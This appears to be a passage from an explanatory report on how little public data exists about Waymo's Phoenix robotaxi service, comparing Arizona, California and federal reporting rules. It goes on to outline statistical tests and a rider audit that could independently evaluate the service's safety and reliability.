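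Ducey's March 2018 order let companies run cars with nobody aboard if they first sent ADOT a written statement, according to a Department of Energy summary. By then Waymo had been running vans with an empty driver's seat in Chandler for four months. The legislature turned much of the order into law in 2021. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813* shows that only one member voted against the bill at its final readings.

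The conditions for driverless operation are in the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*. A company must submit a plan for how the police and the car will deal with each other, and a written statement acknowledging that:

- the car meets the federal safety standards that apply to it and carries the required labels;
- if the driving system fails, the car will reach a "minimal risk condition", which means a reasonably safe stop;
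- the car can obey Arizona's traffic laws, and the company may get a ticket if it doesn't;
- the car has the title, registration, licensing and insurance that the state requires.

The company doesn't have to attach test results, a map of its service area or a record of past driving. The statute contains no approval step either. ADOT can order the cars off the road if the documents are missing, but it doesn't have to judge whether the statement is true. *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*, ADOT's checklist for companies, lists the same two documents and adds no further requirements.

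Once the cars are running, ADOT needs evidence of a safety problem before it can request information. According to Justia's copy of the statute, *28-9708. Enforcement* (2025), the evidence must indicate that a vehicle is probably "not in safe mechanical condition" and likely to endanger people. The company can respond with documents, a meeting or a demonstration. A worn brake would clearly qualify as a reason to ask, but software that drives a mechanically sound car into closed roadworks might not. This could help explain why Arizona took no public action over the freeway incursions of 2026.

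Driverless networks may operate under Arizona's ride-hailing rules, and the Arizona Legislature's *28-9556. Transportation network services* requires ride-hailing companies to keep individual trip records for at least a year and show them to ADOT on request. These records could reveal how many trips Waymo completes in Phoenix. They might not reveal failures, because the statute doesn't specify what a record must contain, and a request that Waymo turned down never became a trip. ADOT doesn't have to request or publish the records.

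After a crash, Waymo has much the same duties as any motorist. If someone is injured, the driverless car must stop and stay at the scene until the company has contacted the police and provided the owner's details. The investigating officer then writes the report. The Arizona Legislature's *28-667. Written accident report* requires a full report if there is an injury, a death, a citation or more than $2,000 of damage, and a shorter one for lesser crashes.

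That $2,000 figure conflicts with the $300 threshold that Teoh and colleagues gave for Arizona. The legislature may have raised the threshold after the years they studied. If $2,000 already applied in those years, a low threshold can't explain why Phoenix's human drivers had such a high recorded crash rate. The $2,000 threshold would also make it less surprising that so many of Waymo's police-reported crashes are missing from the state database.

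Cities can't add disclosure rules of their own, because the 2021 law bars counties and municipalities from imposing requirements on autonomous vehicles, with an exception for airports. Sky Harbor could probably require Waymo to share trip data in exchange for using its kerbs, but Chandler can't require the company to report when its cars block city streets.

Arizona therefore requires no regular reports of miles, trips, waits or stoppages, and no crash reports beyond the ordinary accident duties.

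Amanda Abruzzo, who handles industry relations for ADOT's Motor Vehicle Division, listed "possible codification of reporting requirements" among the state's next steps (Abruzzo (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona*). A 2025 bill to require a human safety operator got as far as its second reading in the state Senate, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

State Senator Bolick introduced a much more ambitious bill in January 2026. The Arizona Legislature's *autonomous vehicles; safety; data* (2026) would make companies report their miles, collisions and near misses every quarter, and ADOT would have to approve each service area. Near misses would include any case where a car and another road user passed through the same spot less than two seconds apart. The bill also provides for yearly independent audits and fines of up to $25,000 per violation, with each day counted separately.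 It appears to have stalled, since the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *SB 1417* (2026) is a second reading the day after its introduction. Even this bill would not require companies to report trips, waits or stoppages, and it would keep the cars' detailed crash data confidential.

### What California's permits reveal

California requires autonomous vehicle permit holders to file reports. Since April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles has required them to report miles, hard braking, system failures and immobilised vehicles as well as collisions, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

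The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates Waymo's passenger service in California. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists the data the agency collects every quarter, including the miles each car drives to reach its passengers, the time it waits between trips, and unfilled requests for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* expanded the reporting of incidents and stoppages.

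Much of this is not public. By August 2026 the CPUC had listed 18 reports on Waymo's full commercial service, going back to spring 2022. Waymo had claimed confidentiality for parts of all 18, and the CPUC still described every claim as "currently under review". Those parts stay unpublished during the review, which has lasted about four years for the oldest reports.

The visible parts of the California data still show far more than is available for Phoenix. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* uses them to study 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles in California between August 2023 and December 2025. Waymo's cars had a passenger aboard for only 53.6% of those miles. The average distance driven without a passenger fell from about 5.1 miles per trip to 2.8, and by the end of 2025 a car waited about 18 minutes between passengers.

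Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, an outside tally of the same filings, reports 3.9 million requests in the last quarter of 2025, of which 95.5% were fulfilled. That leaves about 175,000 unfulfilled requests. Some of those riders may have changed their minds, so the figure is only a rough measure of Waymo's failures.

Outsiders can only estimate Phoenix's trips and passenger miles by applying California's ratios. At California's average of 6.3 miles per trip, the 92.1 million Phoenix miles would represent about 14.7 million trips, close to the 14 million estimated from Waymo's national figures. If the share of miles driven with passengers were the same as in California, people would have been aboard for about 49 million of those miles. Both estimates could be well off, because Phoenix is more spread out than San Francisco and has a different mix of trips.

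The clearest contrast comes from San Francisco, where a power failure put out traffic lights across the city on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before going. At about 5 pm the requests began to overwhelm the agents, and some cars waited at intersections for a response. Waymo suspended the service an hour later.

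Waymo declined to give its numbers on stalled robotaxis publicly at a CPUC conference on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) reported in written answers that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had logged 1,593 stoppages, or about two per car. The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself, so people had to retrieve a car at most 63 times.

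Waymo points out that the count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, and that nobody can be sure an agent's help was needed without reviewing each case. The regulator had also asked how long the stoppages lasted before anyone acted, but Waymo gave no durations in its answer. City officials reported three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response, but acknowledged in a filing published by SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, that their records could not give a complete picture.

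Phoenix has no such count for any day, including the day a software fault jammed Waymo's cars together there. If a summer storm put out the traffic lights in Tempe, no Arizona agency would automatically receive a count of stoppages, and the state has no definition of a stoppage to use in requesting one.

San Francisco's advantage is limited, though, because Waymo called the disclosure voluntary and reserved its right to keep other stoppage data confidential. Without a figure for an ordinary evening, even San Franciscans can't tell how far above normal 1,593 was.

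### The federal crash order

The Standing General Order applies in every state, so it is the main source of required information about Phoenix. A company must report a qualifying crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

The rules on which crashes companies must report have changed. Teoh and colleagues explain that the original rules covered any crash with a death, a trip to hospital, a towed vehicle, an airbag deployment or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. They also covered minor or merely alleged damage, any physical contact with the automated car, and any incident to which it had allegedly contributed. Under these rules, one company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

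An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set a minimum amount of property damage for reporting, close to the thresholds for police reports. The change should remove many reports, since the Institute's researchers had to discard most of the earlier crashes as too minor. A fall in Waymo's Phoenix reports after that date could therefore come entirely from the new rule. Reports of injuries and airbag deployments should be easier to compare before and after the change.

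The public version of each report includes the company's written account of the crash. Nearly all the accounts the researchers read were at least partly blacked out, some of them entirely. This is a serious gap because the account is often the only way to tell a scratched bumper from a more serious collision, or to see what the automated car was doing beforehand.

The database also doesn't distinguish remote staff who steer a car from those who advise it. In the Institute's study, all of Waymo's driverless crashes were labelled as having no operator, while those of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, were labelled as having a remote one. Waymo used remote assistance too, so the labels don't show whether remote staff played a part in a Phoenix crash.

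The data reported under NHTSA's order doesn't include miles driven. NHTSA created the order mainly to find defects, and a regulator can learn a lot about a dangerous fault from a single crash.

### Proposals for better federal data

Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles every month, broken down by location and by whether a human was supervising, either in the car or remotely. They also want NHTSA to mark the most complete record for each crash, so that researchers don't have to remove duplicates by hand, and to give each crash one identifier, even when two robotaxis hit each other.

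Their other proposals would make the reports rely less on the company's own wording. Companies would rate injuries on the five-level scale that police use, from killed to uninjured. They would record damage with standard codes, such as a deformed bumper or broken glass, instead of phrases like "minor damage". Each report would state who or what was driving just before the impact, and companies could no longer black out an entire account.

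These changes would greatly help crash research in Phoenix. With monthly mileage, outsiders could check whether the crash rate rose after a software update or a summer expansion. Standard codes would mean researchers no longer had to read every crash account, a task the Institute considers unsustainable as fleets grow.

Waymo told Claims Journal that it supports stronger reporting rules, "requirements that Waymo already voluntarily meets". It meets the most important one by publishing its driverless miles for each city, but it doesn't meet all of them, because its published totals leave out supervised driving in Phoenix and aren't broken down by month.

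In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was developing federal safety rules for how automated vehicles behave on the road, Claims Journal reported in its coverage of the July study. The administration announced the work after the freeway recall and a series of incidents at emergency scenes. Such rules could make the cars safer around fire engines without requiring any company to publish its mileage.

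### What the public can learn about Phoenix

| Measure | Public for Phoenix? | Who supplies it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | Yes, with nobody in the driver's seat | Waymo, by choice | No |
| Crashes | Yes, with redactions | Waymo, under the federal order | Partly, against police records and insurance claims |
| Trips | No, only national totals | Waymo, by choice | No, though ADOT may inspect trip records |
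| Waits | No | Nobody | Yes, by requesting rides and timing them |
| Completed trips, as a share of those started | No | Nobody | Only by taking many rides |
| Unplanned stops | No, apart from individual incidents | Police, riders and news media | Partly, through police and fire records |
| Remote assistance | No rate, only national staffing | Waymo, when a senator asked | No |
| Empty miles | No, they are mixed into the mileage total | Nobody | No |
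| Freeway access | Partly: the main dates, but not how many riders had approval | Waymo, by choice | Partly, by checking routes in an approved rider's app |

Crashes are the only measure in the table that Waymo must report regularly and that the public can see. They are also the measure on which its record is best, but this doesn't show that the missing figures are bad. Waymo also withholds data in California, where the visible figures on fulfilled requests look respectable, and companies often keep good numbers from their competitors.

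### Reasons for secrecy and reasons for access

Some trip data should stay private. A list of pickup times and addresses could reveal where a person lives, works or sees a doctor, even without a name. Wait times by neighbourhood would show a competitor where Waymo has too few cars, and Uber was preparing to bring another robotaxi company to Phoenix when its arrangement with Waymo ended. A company that publishes its failures when its rivals don't may also look worse than they do, even if its record is no worse.

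These reasons for withholding details are much weaker for monthly citywide totals, which identify no passenger. California has published Waymo's monthly trips and miles throughout its commercial growth there, and Abdelhalim found that trips still rose by an average of 15% a month. Waymo had little robotaxi competition in those years, so disclosure could harm it more in future, but a rival would learn little from a citywide count that it couldn't guess from the mileage.

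A simple way to address the worry that raw numbers mislead is to publish them with an explanation of what they include, as Waymo did after the blackout.

The public has the strongest claim to information about failures that affect people who never chose to use the service. Drivers and fire crews blocked by a stalled robotaxi can't switch to another app, as a rider who dislikes the wait can, and Arizona has taken away their city's power to demand an explanation. Disclosing stoppages and interference with emergency crews is therefore more urgent than disclosing waits or fares. Completion rates fall somewhere in between, because passengers choose the service but can't see the risk of being stranded before they get in.

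A rule that covered every company would also keep one company from looking worse than its rivals because it disclosed more. Arizona would need new legislation to collect data on stoppages, but ADOT can already ask for a year of trip records. A monthly count from those records would replace the rough estimate of 14 million trips with an actual figure.

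## What an independent evaluation would need to show

Even an official count of Waymo's Phoenix trips would be only partly independent of the company, because it would come from Waymo's own records. An evaluation's independence depends on who pays for it, who collects the data, who chooses the measures and who can publish the results, and it may be independent in some of these respects but not others.

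### How independent the existing evidence is

Waymo's safety page is not independent in any of the four ways, although the company publishes the files behind it so that outsiders can redo the calculations. The Insurance Institute's study was independent in every way except its data, which came largely from Waymo. Waymo was a research partner and data supplier for both the Swiss Re claims study and the RideChoice evaluation. Obi collected its own data on fares and wait times, but it benefits from the publicity. Police records and news reports don't depend on Waymo, but they cover only the incidents that somebody noticed.

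A study from the University of California, Berkeley, came closer to full independence. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, using crashes and mileage the companies had reported to regulators. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the Uber drivers and Cruise had more, but the samples were too small to show which was safer.

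The study also shows how easily researchers can lose this kind of access. Uber's 2020 file was 99.99% complete, but Lyft's was only 30% complete. The next year, both companies redacted so much that each file was about 30% complete. Chen and Shladover therefore had only one usable year of data on human driving, from the first year of the pandemic, to compare with robotaxi trips in 2022 and 2023.

An evaluator completely separate from the company would usually lack the best data, because the company holds it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe this as a tension between access and independence. A reasonable compromise in Phoenix would be for an evaluator to use Waymo's data but take none of its money. Waymo could have a few weeks before publication to point out errors and private information, but it could not block the report.

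### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers 15 recommendations for comparing the past crashes of automated vehicles with a human benchmark. RAVE stands for "Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation". The checklist divides the recommendations into 43 items and marks 28 as required.

Most importantly, the evaluation must compare the same kinds of crash, in the same unit, for robotaxis and human drivers. Even a seemingly objective measure, such as the number of vehicles towed, can make robotaxis look worse than they are. A light collision may disable a robotaxi's sensors and leave it needing a tow truck, when an ordinary car could have been driven away.

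If some bias remains, researchers should lean towards assumptions that make the automated vehicle look less safe. They must also:

- report the statistical uncertainty in their results;
- name their data sources and the dates covered;
- state where the cars drove and whether a human supervised them;
- describe the method well enough for someone with the same data to repeat it;
- explain the limits of any attempt to infer serious crashes from minor ones, since the causes often differ.

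The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per million miles instead of miles per crash, which is easy to misread. Improving from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 25%, while improving from 250,000 to 500,000 cuts it by 50%, though both are gains of 250,000 miles.

An evaluator in Phoenix should account for differences in driving conditions, such as location and time of day, which the checklist recommends but doesn't require. The evaluator should also state who paid for the study and who controlled the data, which no item on the checklist covers. Seven of the checklist's 15 authors worked for companies developing self-driving vehicles, including four at Waymo. That is not a reason to reject it, because most of its advice is standard statistical practice. But a company can meet every requirement without letting an outsider see its raw data. Waymo says it designed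 its own crash research to comply with the checklist, and points to a published assessment of how well the research does so.

In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and three other Waymo employees recommend publishing the questions, outcomes and benchmarks before the cars have driven many miles. Otherwise a company with plenty of data could test dozens of outcomes and report only the favorable ones. The published plan should also state how many miles each test will need.

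### Testing whether Waymo crashes less than human drivers

To test this claim, an evaluator needs a complete list of Waymo's crashes and the fleet's total mileage, both broken down by month, place and type of road. The evaluator should compare Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers on the same kinds of streets in the same period, and test freeways separately. The claim would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate were below the human rate, for both injury and airbag crashes. It would fail if the whole interval were above the human rate, and anything in between would be inconclusive.

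Waymo's Phoenix record on surface streets already passes if its mileage and crash reports are accurate, so an independent evaluator should concentrate on checking those reports. To check mileage, the evaluator could read the odometers of randomly chosen cars at the start and end of a quarter and compare the change with Waymo's figures for the same cars, including supervised miles. To check crashes, the evaluator could build a separate list from police reports and insurance claims, then look for each crash in Waymo's reports.

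If *n* independent checks find no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, because a rate of 3/*n* would produce no failures in *n* checks only about 5% of the time. For example, if the evaluator independently found 60 injury crashes and all 60 were in Waymo's reports, Waymo's reports probably omitted fewer than 5% of such crashes.

The same rule gives the mileage needed for a claim about fatal crashes. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 0.022 per million miles. Waymo would have to drive about 136 million miles (3 divided by 0.022) without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower. It had driven 92 million miles in Phoenix by June 2026.

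Waymo's Phoenix record now includes a fatal crash, in which a motorcyclist died in Tempe in 2025. The death counts regardless of fault and raises the required mileage to about 215 million. At its early-2026 pace of about 47 million miles a year, Waymo would reach that total in early 2029 if it had no other fatal crash.

Combining all its cities would give Waymo 271 million miles. If the same human fatal crash rate applies everywhere, that is enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower if it has had one fatal crash, but not if it has had two. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, so its published rates can't show whether it meets this standard.

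These are minimum distances, and a safer car could still fail the test by chance. If Waymo's true fatal crash rate were half the human rate, it would have about a 22% chance of driving 136 million miles without a fatal crash. The table shows how far Waymo would need to drive to have about an 80% chance of passing if it crashed half as often as people do.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time at Waymo's early-2026 pace in Phoenix |
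|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1.95 | 10 million | 2.5 months |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.32 | 15 million | 4 months |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.10 | 194 million | 4 years |
| Fatal crash | 0.022 | 880 million | 19 years |

The first three human rates are Waymo's Phoenix benchmarks, and the last is the Insurance Institute's rate for four cities combined. A larger reduction would take fewer miles to detect. If Waymo's fatal crash rate were 80% below the human rate, about 286 million miles would give it more than an 80% chance of passing.

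### Testing whether Waymo is dependable transport

To test this claim, an evaluator needs to follow every ride request from the moment someone makes it and apply the five reliability measures described earlier. The natural comparison is an Uber or Lyft making the same trip at the same time.

The evaluator should set the passing mark in advance. For example, Waymo might pass if its completion rate is no more than two percentage points below that of human-driven services and nine out of ten cars arrive within five minutes of the time first quoted. The claim would fail if Waymo's completion rate were clearly more than two points lower, or if clearly more than one in ten cars missed the five-minute limit. A stricter standard might be reasonable for airport trips, where delays matter more.

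Testing service reliability takes far fewer observations than testing crash safety, because service failures are probably much more common. By the rule above, 300 trips without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1%. With one failure, it would take about 470 trips to reach the same conclusion. Even if only one trip in 200 fails, Waymo would have just a 22% chance of completing 300 in a row without a failure.

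It may be more useful to estimate the completion rate than to hope for a perfect run. If the true rate is about 95%, the number of trips needed to estimate it to within two percentage points is

1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 456,

or about 460 in round numbers. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level.

Comparing two services takes more trips than evaluating one, because both estimates are uncertain. An evaluator would need about 1,500 trips with each service to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 95% and 97%.

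### Testing whether people inside the map can use it

An evaluation of how well Waymo serves people across its Phoenix service area should start with residents' addresses inside the boundary and measure what share of their ordinary trips Waymo can provide with an acceptable wait, walk, route and fare. Counting trips taken by existing customers can't test this, because they are the people for whom the service already works.

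The evaluation should compare success rates in neighbourhoods near the edge of the service area with those in central ones, and rates in poorer areas with those in richer ones. Estimating a success rate of about 80% to within five points takes about 250 requests in each group. The claim would be well supported if every group had a high success rate and the differences were small. If one part of the service area regularly had no cars in the evening, the claim would be false for the people who live there, even if the citywide average were high.

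An independent evaluation would need a dedicated test with disabled riders. A sighted tester can't show whether a blind passenger could find the car, and someone who can step into a Jaguar can't show how long a power wheelchair user would wait for an accessible vehicle. The evaluator should pay disabled people to take part and publish their results separately, because even a total failure for a small group would barely change the average.

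### A rider audit for Phoenix

One audit could test both reliability and access. Before the first ride, the auditors would publish their plan, save a dated copy of Waymo's map and define what counts as a failure.

They would then draw random starting points, destinations and times. The starting points should follow where people live, and the destinations should follow jobs, shops, clinics and other places people visit, because points spread evenly across the land would send too many testers to golf courses and empty lots. The auditors could also use Waymo's mileage file, which divides the city into squares of about half a square mile, to take extra trips where its cars rarely drive, giving those trips less weight in the citywide result. The schedule should cover nights, weekends and summer storms, and testers shouldn't swap a difficult hour for a convenient one.

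Two testers would meet at each starting point. One would request a Waymo and the other an Uber or Lyft, at the same minute and to the same destination. Both would take their rides, because repeatedly canceling on human drivers would waste the drivers' time.

Each tester would record:

- when they made the request, and whether the company confirmed a car;
- the first quoted wait, price and arrival time;
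- when the car arrived and when the trip began;
- the walk at each end;
- the route, any unexplained stop and any contact with support;
- the final fare, and whether the car reached the requested place.

The evaluation should define its measures exactly. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026), a study of Lyft, counts the wait from the request until the trip begins, rather than until the car arrives, so it includes the time a passenger spends looking for the car. The study also tracks how often drivers cancel trips they have accepted. If an Uber driver cancels, the auditors should keep counting the wait until another driver picks up the tester.

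Some ride requests fail before the company confirms a car. One robotaxi user in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that the app gave no waiting time when no car had accepted the order. Others said cars left after a short wait. The auditors should therefore count a request as failed if the company confirms no car within, say, 20 minutes, and record missed boardings separately.

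The sample needs to be larger than 460 because trips on the same evening can run into the same storm or road closure. Suppose testers take ten trips in a shift and the results within a shift have a correlation of 0.05. The auditors would then need 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many trips, or about 670. A round of 700 pairs would allow for this, at 12 or 13 pairs a day over eight weeks.

The auditors should repeat some trips exactly in every round and choose new ones for the rest. The repeated trips would make it easier to see a change in Waymo's performance, and the new ones would stop the company from improving only the routes in the test. The auditors should run a new round after any recall that changes the driving software, a large expansion, or the return of freeway rides. Because many software updates are not public, they should also repeat the test every few months.

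### Cost, detection and changing software

The audit would be affordable for a university or a transport agency. If each ride cost $25 and took an hour of a tester's time at $30, the 1,400 rides in one round would cost $77,000, plus planning and analysis. On a smaller budget, testers could still gather useful evidence by collecting thousands of quoted waits and fares without taking a ride, though quotes can't show whether the car arrives or finishes the trip.

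Waymo might recognise the testers and treat them better. An account that takes unusual trips at three in the morning is easy to spot, and the company could send its user the nearest car. The auditors should therefore recruit many people with ordinary accounts, limit how often each one rides for the audit and include trips these people would have taken anyway. They could also compare the results with receipts and screenshots from riders who aren't testers. Favouritism would probably affect waits more than driving, because Waymo can give a customer priority for a car but has no control over roadworks on the route.

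Software changes are a harder problem. Jang treats each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers, and notes that any one version often drives few miles in any one place. According to the table above, even a test of airbag crashes might take four months in Phoenix, and Waymo may have replaced the software by then.

No single reporting period is ideal. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo describe several options, including results for one version of the driving system, for a rolling recent period and for all miles to date. The all-time figure is the most precise but the slowest to show a recent change. A rolling 12-month rate for injury and airbag crashes would be a reasonable compromise in Phoenix, though it may combine several versions. Waymo should publish it beside the all-time rate.

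Rare events are hard to measure even when the system is stable. If one trip in 1,000 leaves a passenger stranded, an audit of 700 rides has only about a 50% chance of including at least one such trip. Researchers have proposed statistical shortcuts for estimating rare crashes, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of these methods, concludes that they will probably still depend partly on road testing. The practical way to measure rare service failures is to use the company's logs.

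### What Waymo's logs would add and how to check them

Waymo's logs could cover all of its Phoenix trips, including the one in 1,000 that an audit would probably miss. They could also include requests the company turned down, calls for remote assistance, recoveries by roadside crews, and the software version running. Researchers could calculate a fairer injury rate if the logs listed miles for occupied and empty cars separately.

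The logs could also record dangerous events that don't end in a crash. *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, proposes seven categories, including collisions, near-collisions and breaches of traffic rules. Near-collisions are more common than crashes, so they might reveal a problem sooner. But fewer near-collisions would be evidence of fewer injuries only if researchers had first shown that the two rise and fall together. Lin and colleagues warn against assuming such a link.

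An auditor should receive Waymo's individual records as well as its totals. The auditor would first find the audited rides in the logs. Suppose 35 of the 700 Waymo rides failed, and the logs recorded all 35 failures correctly. By the same reasoning as before, Waymo could still be mislabelling up to about 8% of failures. The other 665 rides would add little assurance, because Waymo has no reason to mislabel successes. The auditor should therefore combine the failures from several rounds.

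In the second check, the auditor would use police and fire logs, tow records and rider complaints to find when and where a Waymo got stuck, then look for matching entries in Waymo's logs. The auditor could also pick random trips from Waymo's logs, including some marked as successful, and ask for the raw video. This would catch a trip like Joel Johnson's in 2021 if the log listed it as completed.

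Waymo could send the auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from the whole file. If anyone edited the file afterwards, its code would no longer match the one the auditor had received. The fingerprint couldn't show that the log was complete in the first place, so the auditor would still need the outside records.

Carmakers already share sensitive data for research through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which brings together the American government and companies that account for nearly 70% of the country's car market. The companies send their data to the MITRE Corporation, an intermediary that protects their identities in the results. An intermediary could also hold Waymo's full Phoenix logs, remove passengers' addresses and let approved researchers run their own calculations, though hiding Waymo's identity would be pointless.

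New York City publishes trip records for large ride-hailing services. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a study of how to run robotaxi fleets, uses the 2025 records. Similar records for Phoenix, with approximate locations instead of addresses, would let anyone study where and when Waymo carries passengers. They would also need to include unsuccessful requests, or they would leave out the people Waymo failed to serve.
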